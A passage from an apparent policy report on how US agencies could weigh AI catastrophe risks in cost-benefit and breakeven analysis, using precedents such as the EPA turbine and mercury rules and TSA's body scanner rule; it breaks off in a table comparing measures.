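The calculation treats each outbreak as a $1 trillion loss and ignores any effect of screening DNA orders on attackers who don't use AI. If the risk rises steadily between the first two rows, the rule breaks even when about 16 percent of novices succeed. The forecasters expected 7 percent to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030, so by their figures the rule would not break even this decade. With GovAI's average of 2 million deaths, it would break even at a success rate slightly above 5 percent.

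A researcher could give an agency this whole table and propose that the result of a repeat trial determine when the rule takes effect. The probabilities in the table are still opinions, but the agency, the AI companies and their critics could all observe the success rate. The new trial would need many more participants, or more time for them to work, because a trial the size of the first could not reliably distinguish a success rate of 7 percent from one of 16 percent.

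It is less clear whom the agency should ask for the probabilities. Superforecasters came closest to the trial result and virologists did worst, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps with a particular step of an attack. Some were interested in using language models to simulate experts, and others worried about the lack of evidence that this works.

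Using only the forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately would have changed the estimate of outbreak risk slightly. The 15 most accurate gave a median of 0.18 percent before they saw the results, compared with 0.3 percent for the full panel. The middle half of the full panel ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200, and the most accurate forecasters disagreed by a factor of more than 70.

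## US agencies and the benefits they leave unquantified

An agency that finds catastrophe estimates too scattered to use can describe the danger in words and put no figure on the benefit of preventing it. Researchers who want officials to have numbers fear that readers would then count the benefit as zero. US agencies have left benefits unquantified for decades, and legal scholars and economists have studied the results, so past rules offer some evidence on whether this happens.

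### The fuel-economy ruling

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets fuel-economy standards, which limit how much fuel new vehicles may use. When it analyzed one set of standards, it gave no value to the carbon dioxide emissions they would avoid, because estimates of that value varied. This made stricter standards look worse than they were, since the analysis counted the extra cost to manufacturers but not the extra emissions avoided.

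In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* that the agency's failure to put a value on avoided emissions was arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. Leaving out a benefit counts it as zero, and if three economists value a ton of avoided emissions at $5, $20 and $80, none of them supports a value of zero. Masur and Posner (2016) cite the case in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* but call such rulings rare.

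By 2010 several agencies had formed a working group to agree on a common figure for the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of all the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide does over time. An agency can multiply this figure by the tons a rule avoids and add the result to the rule's other benefits.

The price depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with climate science. One is the discount rate, which has a large effect because much of the harm lies far in the future. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth about $5.20 today at 3 percent and 12 cents at 7 percent, the two rates in Circular A-4. Analysts must also decide whether to count harm in other countries. Officials who want a lower price can choose the higher rate and count only domestic harm, without disputing any temperature forecast. They could adjust a numerical estimate of AI catastrophe in the same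 ways, and people could also dispute the probability.

Officials can also shrink a benefit by declaring it unquantifiable. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) describes how the EPA did this in 2017, when it proposed repealing a rule that protected wetlands. The agency moved benefits it had previously quantified into the unquantifiable category, which cut its estimate of the rule's benefits by 85 to 90 percent. Because the agency's comparison counted benefits described only in words as zero, the benefits no longer exceeded the costs, which supported the case for repeal.

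### The 2026 turbine rule

The EPA's most prominent recent decision to stop putting a dollar value on a benefit concerns stationary combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate electricity or drive machinery. These turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles in the air. Long-term exposure to either pollutant is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death.

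In November 2024 the EPA proposed tighter limits on nitrogen oxides from new turbines. The proposal's analysis estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The EPA released the final rule on January 12, 2026, without any such estimate. It had called the proposal's analysis a regulatory impact analysis, but it titled the final rule's analysis *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026).

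The EPA argued that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the value of reducing fine particles and ozone. In the same passage, quoted in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the agency added that the effects have become more uncertain as overall emissions have fallen. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that the EPA said it would no longer monetize these benefits, which suggests the change goes beyond turbines.

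The final standard was also weaker than the proposal. The EPA had proposed basing the limits for most turbines on selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides (NOx) from the exhaust. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* explains that the final rule requires this system only for new, large turbines that run at more than 45 percent of capacity over a year. The EPA expects the final rule to cut emissions much less than it had expected the proposal to. The law firm Taft titled its account of the rule *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*. The two titles can both be right if Taft was comparing the rule with the previous standards and the Sabin Center was comparing it with the proposal.

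The documents don't establish that the EPA weakened the standard because it had stopped counting the health benefits. The agency had new leaders by then, who may have chosen the standard for other reasons and dropped the estimate separately.

Critics object to both decisions. In the Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026), one of the group's attorneys calls the rule "far weaker than what was proposed in 2024". The group later joined the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club in petitioning the EPA to reconsider and strengthen it. Resources for the Future, a research institute, defends the peer-reviewed methods the agency had used for decades.

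Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* quotes an EPA spokesperson's reply that the agency still considers health effects: "Not monetizing does not equal not considering". This defense has some legal basis, because the agency can set air quality rules without a cost-benefit analysis. Taft reports that the EPA's specific reason for not monetizing was that estimates of the health effects of changes in nitrogen oxides are too uncertain to rely on in a formal regulatory setting.

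Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about AI extinction estimates, and the uncertainty is real in both cases. But an agency worried about false precision can publish a wide range and explain it, which is closer to the guidance in Circular A-4. The EPA also continued to estimate compliance costs and cost savings, which are uncertain too. A reader who sees numbers only for costs may be more misled than one who sees rough numbers for both costs and benefits.

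Leaving out fine particles makes an unusually large difference. Sinden examined 33 of the EPA's analyses of Clean Air Act rules. In 15 of them, reductions in particles were the only benefit the agency quantified, and in four more they made up at least 99 percent of the monetized total. Under the EPA's 2026 approach, these 19 analyses would have shown almost no monetized benefits.

### Rules issued without a stated benefit

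Individual cases can't show how often agencies leave benefits out. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, therefore collected every major rule that federal agencies issued from 2010 through 2013, 106 in all:

| What the agency quantified | Rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
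| Neither | 11 |

Agencies issued 47 major rules, or 44 percent, without quantifying any benefits. If officials always treated unquantified benefits as zero, they should have rejected the 36 rules with quantified costs but no quantified benefits, unless a law required those rules.

Those 36 rules were not typical, however, because most had fairly low costs or were ones that Congress had ordered the agency to write. Excluding four that saved money, they cost an average of about $150 million each, compared with $750 million for rules with some quantified costs and some quantified benefits. The hypothetical $2 billion rule against AI catastrophe would cost more than 13 times that $150 million average.

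The sample also contains only rules that agencies issued, so it omits any that officials abandoned because the benefits were hard to quantify. Victor Gilinsky, a former nuclear commissioner, told Masur and Posner that people thought the NRC used to "stack the deck" against regulation by refusing to quantify benefits other than health. Masur and Posner could not verify this, but they think such omissions often lead to too little regulation.

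For 77 of the 106 rules, agencies said they left costs or benefits unquantified because of missing data, modeling difficulties or similar problems. They called a cost or benefit unquantifiable in principle for only nine rules. An agency writing a rule against AI catastrophe would probably give the more common reason, which implies that better research could help.

The Regulatory Review reports that 11 rules in fiscal year 2023, or 36.7 percent, "did not quantify either costs or benefits." This could mean that the 11 rules had no figures at all, or that each lacked figures for costs, benefits or both. In Masur and Posner's sample, 10 percent of rules had no figures at all and 53 percent lacked them for costs, benefits or both. The 2023 result is much worse than theirs on the first reading and somewhat better on the second. The 2023 figure also leaves out rules that only determine who receives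 federal money, so the two samples aren't fully comparable.

Neither count shows whether the missing benefits were large. Amy Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, looked for evidence of their size in 45 analyses that the EPA prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 36 of them, the agency left out benefits that it described as important, significant or substantial, although it hedged that description in nine cases. She chose the EPA because many people consider it the best federal agency at cost-benefit analysis.

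In 30 of the 45 analyses, the benefits that the EPA monetized exceeded the costs, so including the missing benefits could not have changed whether the rule was worth having, though it might have supported a stricter one. In the other 15, the monetized benefits fell short of the costs, or might have. The EPA described the missing benefits as important in eight of those, but in only three did it calculate how large they would have to be to make up the shortfall. For the other five rules, officials could read that important benefits were missing, but not how large those benefits had to be to justify the rule.

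Thirteen of the rules were meant to reduce toxic air pollutants, but the EPA put no dollar value on those reductions. Nearly all the monetized benefits came from removing fine particles, which the same equipment also captured. A rule against AI catastrophe could gain support in the same way. If its testing requirements also prevented ordinary fraud and smaller cyberattacks, those benefits might cover much of the cost, and the agency could describe the catastrophe in words instead of numbers.

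### Deepwater drilling and mercury

After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Department of the Interior issued one of the rules in Masur and Posner's sample, which required new safety measures for deepwater drilling. The only benefit the department claimed was preventing another catastrophic spill. Companies had drilled 4,123 deepwater wells and had one such spill, so the department put the baseline risk at 1 in 4,123 per well. But it could not estimate how much the new measures would lower that risk, and it gave no value for avoiding a spill.

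The agency gave no estimate of the loss, but one can be made from BP's costs, which had reached $42.2 billion by February 2013. Masur and Posner consider that figure a reasonable estimate of the total harm. Multiplying it by the baseline risk gives an expected loss of about $10 million per well, so measures that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $1 million per well.

One spill is very little evidence for a baseline. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 163,000 to 1 in 740, which makes the same measures worth anywhere from $26,000 to $5.7 million per well. Masur and Posner also fault the agency for counting wells without accounting for how many years each had operated. Even so, the department had a better basis for a number than anyone has for an AI catastrophe. It issued the rule without a number, a few months after a widely seen disaster. An agency that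 wanted to prevent the first AI catastrophe could not count on the support that such a disaster creates.

The EPA's 2012 rule on mercury from power plants did worse in court. The agency estimated a cost of $9.6 billion a year and total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, almost all from reducing fine particles. It put a dollar value on only one effect of mercury, the loss of intelligence in children whose mothers ate freshwater fish that someone in the family had caught.

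The EPA estimated that mercury affected 239,000 such children a year and lowered each child's IQ by about a tenth of a point, for a total loss of 25,545 points. The rule would reduce mercury in the water by about 2 percent and so prevent the loss of roughly 510 points. The agency valued these at about $10,000 each, or $5 million in total. It left out commercially caught fish, damage to memory, possible heart disease and harm to wildlife.

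In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate mercury from power plants. The justices compared $9.6 billion in costs with $5 million in benefits, because only the benefits of reducing mercury counted at that stage. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it wasn't rational to impose billions in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits".

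Masur and Posner believe a fuller account of the benefits of reducing mercury might have saved the rule. To show how large the missing benefits could be, they suppose that mercury gives each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1-in-50,000 chance of a fatal heart attack. Mercury would then kill about 335 people, and a 2 percent reduction would save nearly seven. At the EPA's value of $7.4 million per life, that is worth about $49 million, ten times the benefit to children.

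The example supports them less than they suggest. Adding $49 million lowers the ratio of costs to benefits only to about 180 to 1, which would probably still have struck the Court as absurd. The missing benefits would have had to be worth billions to change the comparison. An agency should quantify a benefit so that readers know its size, even if it turns out to be too small to help the rule.

### Whether agencies should guess

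Masur and Posner want agencies to state a subjective probability whenever data are lacking. They imagine a factory that starts using a chemical known to cause cancer in rats at very high doses. An official at the workplace safety agency proposes that the factory supply masks, at a cost of $1 million. A White House economist objects that no study has shown any harm to people, so the benefits are zero.

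The official has worked on such chemicals for decades and thinks this one is probably dangerous. Asked for figures, she guesses that it gives each of the 100 exposed workers a 1 percent chance of fatal cancer. That is one expected death, and the example values preventing it at $6 million. She also expects half of the workers to get ten headaches each, and values avoiding a headache at $20, which adds $10,000. On these guesses, the masks are worth about six times their cost. They would still be worth buying if the cancer risk were as low as 1 in 600.

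Her guess might be wrong, but Masur and Posner think using zero would be more arbitrary, since that would disregard the evidence from the rats and everything else she has learned. They would require agencies to publish such guesses, plan how to test them and revise them after a set period, perhaps one year or five. OIRA would track how accurate each agency's guesses were and give less weight to agencies that often had to revise theirs. If a revised estimate showed that a rule's costs exceeded its benefits, the agency would have to change or repeal it.

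These safeguards would work well for headaches but badly for an AI catastrophe. Suppose an agency thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 5 percent, which averages about 2.5 percent. After five years without a catastrophe, it should lower that average only to about 2.2 percent, and OIRA would have learned almost nothing about whether the agency estimates such risks well. The agency could much more quickly test intermediate claims, such as how many novices can complete a laboratory task with help from AI.

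The official in the example has also seen many chemicals that looked dangerous and found out which of them were. Masur and Posner treat her intuition as useful information because it comes from that experience. AI researchers have seen how models behave in tests, but none of them has seen a series of possible catastrophes and learned how often they happen.

Sinden is skeptical of the proposal even for environmental rules. Masur and Posner suspect that agencies call benefits unquantifiable to avoid embarrassing results. Sinden thinks agencies more often have an incentive to quantify, because numbers give them credibility with the public and with OIRA. She worries that guesses would let political motives into the analysis, or make people suspect such motives, and lead to endless disputes. Masur and Posner accept that biased officials could choose convenient figures, but point out that officials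 rely on their beliefs anyway and that a published figure is easier to check.

The wetlands analysis supports both sides. Officials moved the result in a politically convenient direction, as Sinden fears, but they did it by removing numbers. Critics could say exactly what had changed because the earlier analysis had included those numbers.

Sinden prefers standards that require less information. Under a feasibility standard, an agency first finds that there is significant harm to prevent, then requires the strictest controls that are technically possible and that the industry can afford. It doesn't have to put a value on the harm. She gives the example of lead in gasoline, which the EPA might never have phased out if it had first needed to quantify the benefits, because much of the evidence of harm to children came from comparing their health as lead levels fell.

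An AI agency could use a feasibility standard to require safety tests that the leading developers can afford. It would still have to show that there was significant harm to prevent, and critics of AI extinction estimates are least willing to defer on that point. Affordability is also a poor guide to how much safety is worth buying, since it depends on a company's finances rather than the value of the test.

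### Cost-benefit review of a frontier AI rule

These disputes matter partly because people use the analyses to stop rules. But a weak analysis may not stop a rule on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of the rules they sent to the office for review and OIRA returned fewer than 1 percent. Politics and other objections explain some of those withdrawals.

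Many analyses are too thin to influence the rule they accompany. Some are a few pages of description that officials write after they have decided what to do. OIRA's staff can usually improve an analysis but not redo it, because the White House wants its rules finished. The staff have more influence over narrow technical rules with good data, where the figures can show that one limit is better than another. A rule that sets a numerical threshold for an AI test might therefore face closer economic review than a broad duty to manage catastrophic risk.

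Courts have also tended to defer to agencies on these questions. Companies challenge most major rules, and roughly 30 percent of the rules that reach a judgment fail, but usually for reasons such as faulty procedure or a lack of legal authority. When judges examine the economics, they mainly ask whether the agency gave a reason for each choice. They have accepted a data-collection rule intended to help prevent financial crises, although the agency described the benefits only in words. Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, thinks even a $600 million rule against financial crises could survive without quantified benefits if the agency explained why it could not estimate them.

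Financial crises are a much better comparison for an AI catastrophe than mercury, because they are rare, very damaging and hard to predict. But they have happened many times, so an agency doesn't have to convince a judge that they are possible.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The decision concerns the meaning of statutes, so it doesn't directly change how judges review a cost-benefit analysis, but it could encourage them to question agencies more generally. It also makes it riskier for an agency to base AI rules on an old law that doesn't mention AI.

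The present administration has changed White House review of regulations more than judicial review. Since 2025, agencies have had to offset the costs of new rules, and the offsets ignore benefits, whether or not they are quantified. A president can also block or approve an AI rule regardless of the quality of its analysis. A catastrophe estimate would probably matter most if officials were undecided, or if the rule qualified for the national security exemption and the agency still had to justify it.

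An estimate could become more important if a later administration wanted to repeal the rule. An analysis of the repeal would count the savings to companies, $2 billion a year in the example, as benefits and the lost protection as a cost. If the original analysis had described the catastrophe only in words, officials could list the savings and leave the cost blank. An earlier estimate would give challengers a figure to cite in court and make it harder for the agency to omit the risk without explanation, though the rule might still be repealed.

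### When silence counts as zero

Some economists have deliberately counted unquantified benefits as zero. In a study of 136 rules, Robert Hahn did this for dozens, including rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and protected farm workers from toxic pesticides. He argued that this encourages agencies to produce better figures, that any other number would be arbitrary, and that officials can still weigh the missing benefits separately. Masur and Posner reply that an incentive is useless if agencies can't get the data.

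Readers often just add up the numbers they have, which counts any benefit described only in words as zero, however serious the description. In its 2014 report to Congress, OIRA put the annual net benefits of federal regulation in President Obama's first term at $200 billion, and warned only several pages later that the figures were incomplete. Hahn and a colleague used a similar report to conclude that 14 of 95 major rules would probably fail a cost-benefit test, although the agencies had not quantified everything.

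In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on asbestos. The court accepted that unquantified benefits can "tip the balance in close cases", but it would not let them outweigh a large gap between quantified costs and benefits. Agencies sometimes rely on unquantified benefits even when the gap is large, particularly after a disaster or when Congress has told them to act, as with the drilling rule and the Affordable Care Act rules in Masur and Posner's sample.

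The size of the gap between an AI rule's cost and its quantified benefits would therefore matter a great deal. If the $2 billion rule prevented $1.9 billion a year in fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, a careful description of the catastrophe might be enough to justify the last $100 million. If it prevented only $50 million, the description would have to justify nearly the whole cost, and an official adding up the figures would see a $1.95 billion loss. A researcher who declined to give a figure in that case would be relying on Congress to require the rule or on officials to look beyond the total.

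## Breakeven thresholds in antiterrorism rules and in AI safety spending

US security agencies can calculate a breakeven threshold for an antiterrorism rule even when they can't quantify its benefit. They know roughly what a rule costs and what an attack would destroy, but they don't publish a probability of attack. The rule on airport body scanners is a useful case because the agency published its calculation and critics disputed whether the scanners worked.

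### The body scanner rule

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing body scanners at American airports in 2008. The scanners bounce radio waves off the body and can find plastic explosives that a metal detector would miss. In 2011 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to hold the public rulemaking it had skipped. TSA proposed a rule in 2013 and, in response to public comments, added a breakeven analysis to the final version, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

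TSA followed the threshold method in the 2003 text of Circular A-4. It estimated the cost of the scanners from 2008 through 2017 at $2.1 billion, or $204.57 million a year after discounting. It then considered a bombing that destroys a domestic flight and kills everyone on board. A Boeing 737-700 that is 80 percent full carries about 110 people. TSA valued each life at $9.1 million, so their deaths would be a loss of about $1 billion. The aircraft and the emergency response would add $79 million.

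Dividing the loss by the yearly cost gives the longest interval between prevented attacks at which the scanners still pay for themselves:

| Aircraft | Assumed loss | Scanners must prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | $4,811 million | 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2,791 million | 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1,434 million | 7.0 years |
| Airbus A320 | $1,305 million | 6.4 years |
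| Boeing 737-700 | $1,075 million | 5.3 years |

The bottom three rows are the better guide, because TSA itself describes the two largest aircraft as typical of international travel.

The result depends only moderately on the cost. TSA's estimate of the yearly cost had fallen by almost a third since the proposal, mainly because the agency now counted only the hours that staff spent operating scanners. With the old estimate, the range would have been one attack every 3.6 to 16.3 years. The ten-year total includes about $1.4 billion that TSA, airports and passengers had paid by the end of 2014 and could not recover. Only the remaining $236 million a year was relevant to deciding whether to continue, and using that figure gives a range of one attack every 4.6 to 20.4 years.

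The assumed loss from an attack matters more. TSA left out the wider economic damage, although it quoted Cass Sunstein's remark that fear is a real social cost, since frightened people may stop flying. If an attack did $50 billion in total damage, the scanners would break even by preventing just one every 244 years.

### Whether the scanners met the threshold

TSA did not estimate how many attacks the scanners prevent. It listed four plots involving non-metallic explosives between 2001 and 2012, but a scanner at an American checkpoint would not have screened the bombs in any of them. Richard Reid, who hid a bomb in his shoe, boarded his flight in Paris, and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who hid one in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009, boarded in Amsterdam. Other plotters sent bombs as cargo inside printer cartridges, and the 2012 device never reached an airport.

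The absence of attacks is also weak evidence. No passenger blew up a domestic flight in the seven years between the September 2001 attacks and the first scanners. If such attacks happened once every 5.3 years on average, the chance of seeing none in seven years would still be about 26 percent. At one every 23.5 years, the chance would be 74 percent. Given this record, an official could reasonably believe either that the scanners meet the threshold or that they don't.

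The threshold is harder to meet if the scanners miss bombs. If they catch only half of the bombs that metal detectors miss, bombers would have to try twice as often for the scanners to break even. According to Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, thought it unclear whether a scanner would have detected the Christmas Day bomb. GAO later found that TSA did not collect or analyze data that could have improved the system's performance.

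Harper, Mueller and Stewart, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told TSA in comments on the proposal that the scanners were not cost-effective and might not stop attacks at all. They also argued that some passengers would drive to avoid the scanners, and that driving is more dangerous than flying. If each life is valued at $9.1 million, about 22 extra road deaths a year would cost as much as the scanners. The scanners would then have to prevent an attack every 2.6 to 11.8 years to break even. TSA's summary of costs and benefits lists no unquantified costs, although commenters had complained about privacy and said they had stopped flying.

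TSA answered in part that scanners deter attackers. It quoted the terrorism researchers Andrew Morral and Brian Jackson, who wrote in 2009 that a radiation detector at a port could be worth its price even if it never found anything. That is true, but it means that a scanner that catches no bombers could be either very effective or useless. Deterrence also benefits the public much less if a bomber gives up on aircraft and attacks a train instead.

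TSA may have known more than it published. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011) includes a classified risk analysis, which the government didn't declassify until April 2024, eight years after the final rule. Anyone challenging the rule in 2016 could check TSA's breakeven arithmetic but couldn't read that analysis. Challengers of an AI rule could easily face the same problem if the rule relied on intelligence reports or a company's confidential tests.

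Sunstein has defended breakeven analysis as a sensible approach when agencies can't quantify a benefit. He considers it most helpful when they know enough to set an upper or lower bound, or can compare the benefit with one they have already valued. The scanner rule partly supports him, because whether terrorists would bring down a 737 every five years is a clearer question to debate than whether the scanners are worthwhile. But an official who answers yes has estimated a probability, and the law professors Masur and Posner want agencies to publish such guesses.

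The threshold also doesn't show whether another measure would be better. TSA considered relying on metal detectors alone, or adding pat-downs, explosive swabs or scans for a random selection of passengers, but its summary describes the advantages and disadvantages of these options only in words. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, scored the analysis behind the 2013 proposal at 11 points out of 30. It gave TSA one point out of five on whether the agency had picked the option with the greatest net benefits or explained why not.

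The breakeven threshold can change depending on which alternative a rule is compared with. Suppose random scanning cost half as much as scanning everyone and prevented 80 percent as many attacks. The other half of the money would buy only a fifth of the protection. To justify that extra spending, full scanning would have to prevent an attack every 2.1 to 9.4 years, two and a half times as often as TSA's table implies.

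### What it would be worth to avoid extinction

An economist who assumes a probability can reverse the calculation and work out how much protection is worth buying. Jones starts with a rough calculation that values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 a person, then supports it with a fuller model. In most of the scenarios he considers, the model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year.

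Jones reaches this result by counting only people who already exist and valuing their lives as agencies do. Some arguments for preventing extinction rely instead on the enormous number of people who would otherwise never be born, and many officials would hesitate to base a rule on those arguments.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), he says that we don't quite know what the risk is, but that a 1 percent probability would be enough to justify economically large measures. His 1 percent is therefore an assumption, and it would be a mistake to list it among expert forecasts.

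Jones's result also depends on how much of the risk the spending removes, as a calculation simpler than his model shows. US GDP is about $90,000 per person, so spending 1 percent of it each year for twenty years costs about $18,000 per person before discounting. If removing the whole risk is worth $100,000 per person, that spending breaks even when it removes 18 percent of the risk. Spending 5 percent of GDP breaks even only if it removes 90 percent.

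*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs, on everyone's behalf, the wealth that transformative AI could bring against the danger. If the risk of extinction came all at once, when AI took over, the planner would accept it only if it were below 0.28 percent. If nobody could halt AI development, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even with a low estimate of the risk such as AI researcher Yann LeCun's.

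The paper concludes that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But its 10 percent figure is the share of consumption a planner would pay to make the good outcome certain, and no available spending can do that. If the next billion dollars of safety research would remove very little of the risk, the planner could be right to spend much less than 10 percent.

### When almost any rule passes

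Breakeven analysis looks like a way around the missing probability, and for moderate losses it partly is. For extinction it gives almost no guidance. If an AI catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the loss at $10 million a life would be $80 quadrillion. The hypothetical rule that costs $2 billion a year would then have to lower the yearly risk by only one chance in 40 million:

| People killed | Loss | Required reduction in yearly risk |
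|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 5,000 |
| Everyone in the United States | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Everyone in the world | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 40 million |

An official can form some opinion about whether a rule prevents one disaster in 500 years. But she cannot tell a risk reduction of one in 40 million from one in 4 billion, although the rule passes at the first figure and fails at the second. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at about 0.005 percent. By that estimate, the rule would pass if it removed one part in 2,000 of the risk, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could detect so small an effect.

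Much more expensive rules would also pass a breakeven test. Eliminating all of the risk that the superforecasters estimated would be worth about $3.9 trillion a year, more than a tenth of American output, so an agency could make its rule many times more expensive and still claim that the benefits exceeded the costs. Opposing policies can both pass, such as a ban on releasing open models that costs $20 billion a year and a $20 billion subsidy for open models so that defenders can use them. Each has to lower the risk by one in 4 million to break even, and each has supporters who sincerely believe that it lowers the risk by far more.

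Physicists met the same difficulty when some people feared that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* suggests that an acceptable risk might have to be well below one in a quadrillion a year. If the Earth's destruction is valued at $80 quadrillion, a risk of one in a quadrillion a year is an expected loss of only $80 a year. The paper concedes that some forms of cost-benefit analysis might therefore find its limit too strict. But it adds that such an analysis can show only that the benefits justify a risk, not that the risk is negligible.

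### Rules that might raise the risk

A tiny threshold hides a further problem, which is that the rule might make catastrophe more likely. Suppose the $2 billion rule changes the yearly risk of extinction by one in 100,000, but nobody is sure in which direction. If *q* is the probability that it lowers the risk, then

expected net benefit = (2*q* − 1) × $800 billion − $2 billion

The $800 billion is one hundred-thousandth of $80 quadrillion. The rule breaks even at a *q* of 50.125 percent, so its cost has almost no influence on the decision. If an official reports that the rule needs to lower the risk by only one in 40 million, it sounds easy to justify, but she actually has to decide whether it is more likely to help than to harm.

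A smaller chance of harm can also outweigh a larger chance of benefit. If the rule has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in 100,000 and a 40 percent chance of raising it by two in 100,000, it raises the risk by one in 500,000 on average, an expected loss of $160 billion a year.

Safety measures can backfire in less obvious ways than by driving developers abroad. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI to a rock climber who will eventually fall. A fall from four feet may bruise her, but if a friend gives her chalk for a better grip, she climbs higher and falls from a height that could kill her. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, a safety measure that delays the first failure until the system is more powerful makes the outcome worse.

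The conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they are strong. A safety measure might prevent the failure, or delay it long enough for researchers to find a better measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that what researchers learn about safety now will also protect later, stronger systems. Its results depend on how well that knowledge carries over. A researcher advising an agency could usefully say which of these assumptions she makes, since a measure that only works on today's models might have the climber's problem.

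### Losses that officials can picture

The threshold regains some meaning when the loss is smaller and better defined. RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government on security, has started to study AI in this way. RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page lists an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. It appears to be by David Frelinger and Brian Jackson, the researcher TSA had quoted on deterrence.

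*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) summarizes that earlier work, in which Jackson and Frelinger used past accidents, cyber incidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. All of them fall well below a national or global catastrophe, but Jackson thinks enough of them could offset much of what a country gains from AI.

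One of his comparisons is the faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike released in 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. It cost US firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. If AI incidents did similar damage, the $2 billion rule would have to prevent one every two and a half years to break even on the US figure, or one every six and a half years on the global figure. Officials can compare these rates with how often such failures happen and how many of them the rule would have stopped.

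If the rule passes this test, nobody has to settle the argument about extinction. If it fails, the official knows how much of the cost she is asking people to bear solely because of the risk of extinction. Jackson also expects some accidents to be unavoidable, because AI agents will work inside systems too complicated for their designers to foresee every failure. A rule might then justify its cost by making accidents less damaging, and an agency could count that benefit in the same calculation.

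The size of the disaster matters just as much for research spending. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, describes a study that applies breakeven analysis to a major national investment in trustworthy AI, under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. A hypothetical $10 billion program shows why the analysis needs more than one set of assumptions. To break even, the program would have to lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points if the disaster cost $100 billion, and by one point if it cost $1 trillion. If the disaster killed everyone, lowering its chance by one in 8 million would be enough.

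An analyst could cap the loss from extinction at twenty years of American output, or about $600 trillion, by arguing that a country can't pay more than it produces. The $2 billion rule would then break even at one in 300,000, which is still far too small for anyone to judge.

A breakeven threshold is more informative when the risk is weighed against a large benefit. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether science is still worth funding if it also helps people cause biological catastrophes. Science makes people richer and healthier, so the danger has to be considerable before it cancels those gains. The paper finds that biological catastrophes would cancel them if they killed an extra 0.16 percent of the population a year.

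The threshold is about 77 times the figure the paper derives from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and about four times the figure from the experts. Readers who trust neither group can still assess the threshold because the paper also expresses it as events. Reaching it would take a biological catastrophe that kills half of humanity once every 320 years, or a bioterrorist attack that kills 1 percent every six and a half years. Someone who finds either rate plausible has reason to oppose the funding, but most people probably won't find them plausible.

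An AI agency could do the same by counting the benefits that a rule delays as well as what companies spend on compliance. If a strict rule cost 1 percent of American GDP in lost progress, or about $300 billion a year, the threshold for a catastrophe that killed a million people would rise from one in 5,000 to 3 percent a year. Few forecasters expect a yearly risk that high. But for a catastrophe that killed eight billion people, the threshold would still be only one in 270,000.

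### Comparing measures with one another

An agency can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing several measures against the same danger. The table below uses invented costs and effects:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Share removed per $1 billion | Baseline needed if 1 million die | Baseline needed if 8 billion die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $0.2 billion | 3% | 15% | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 12 million |
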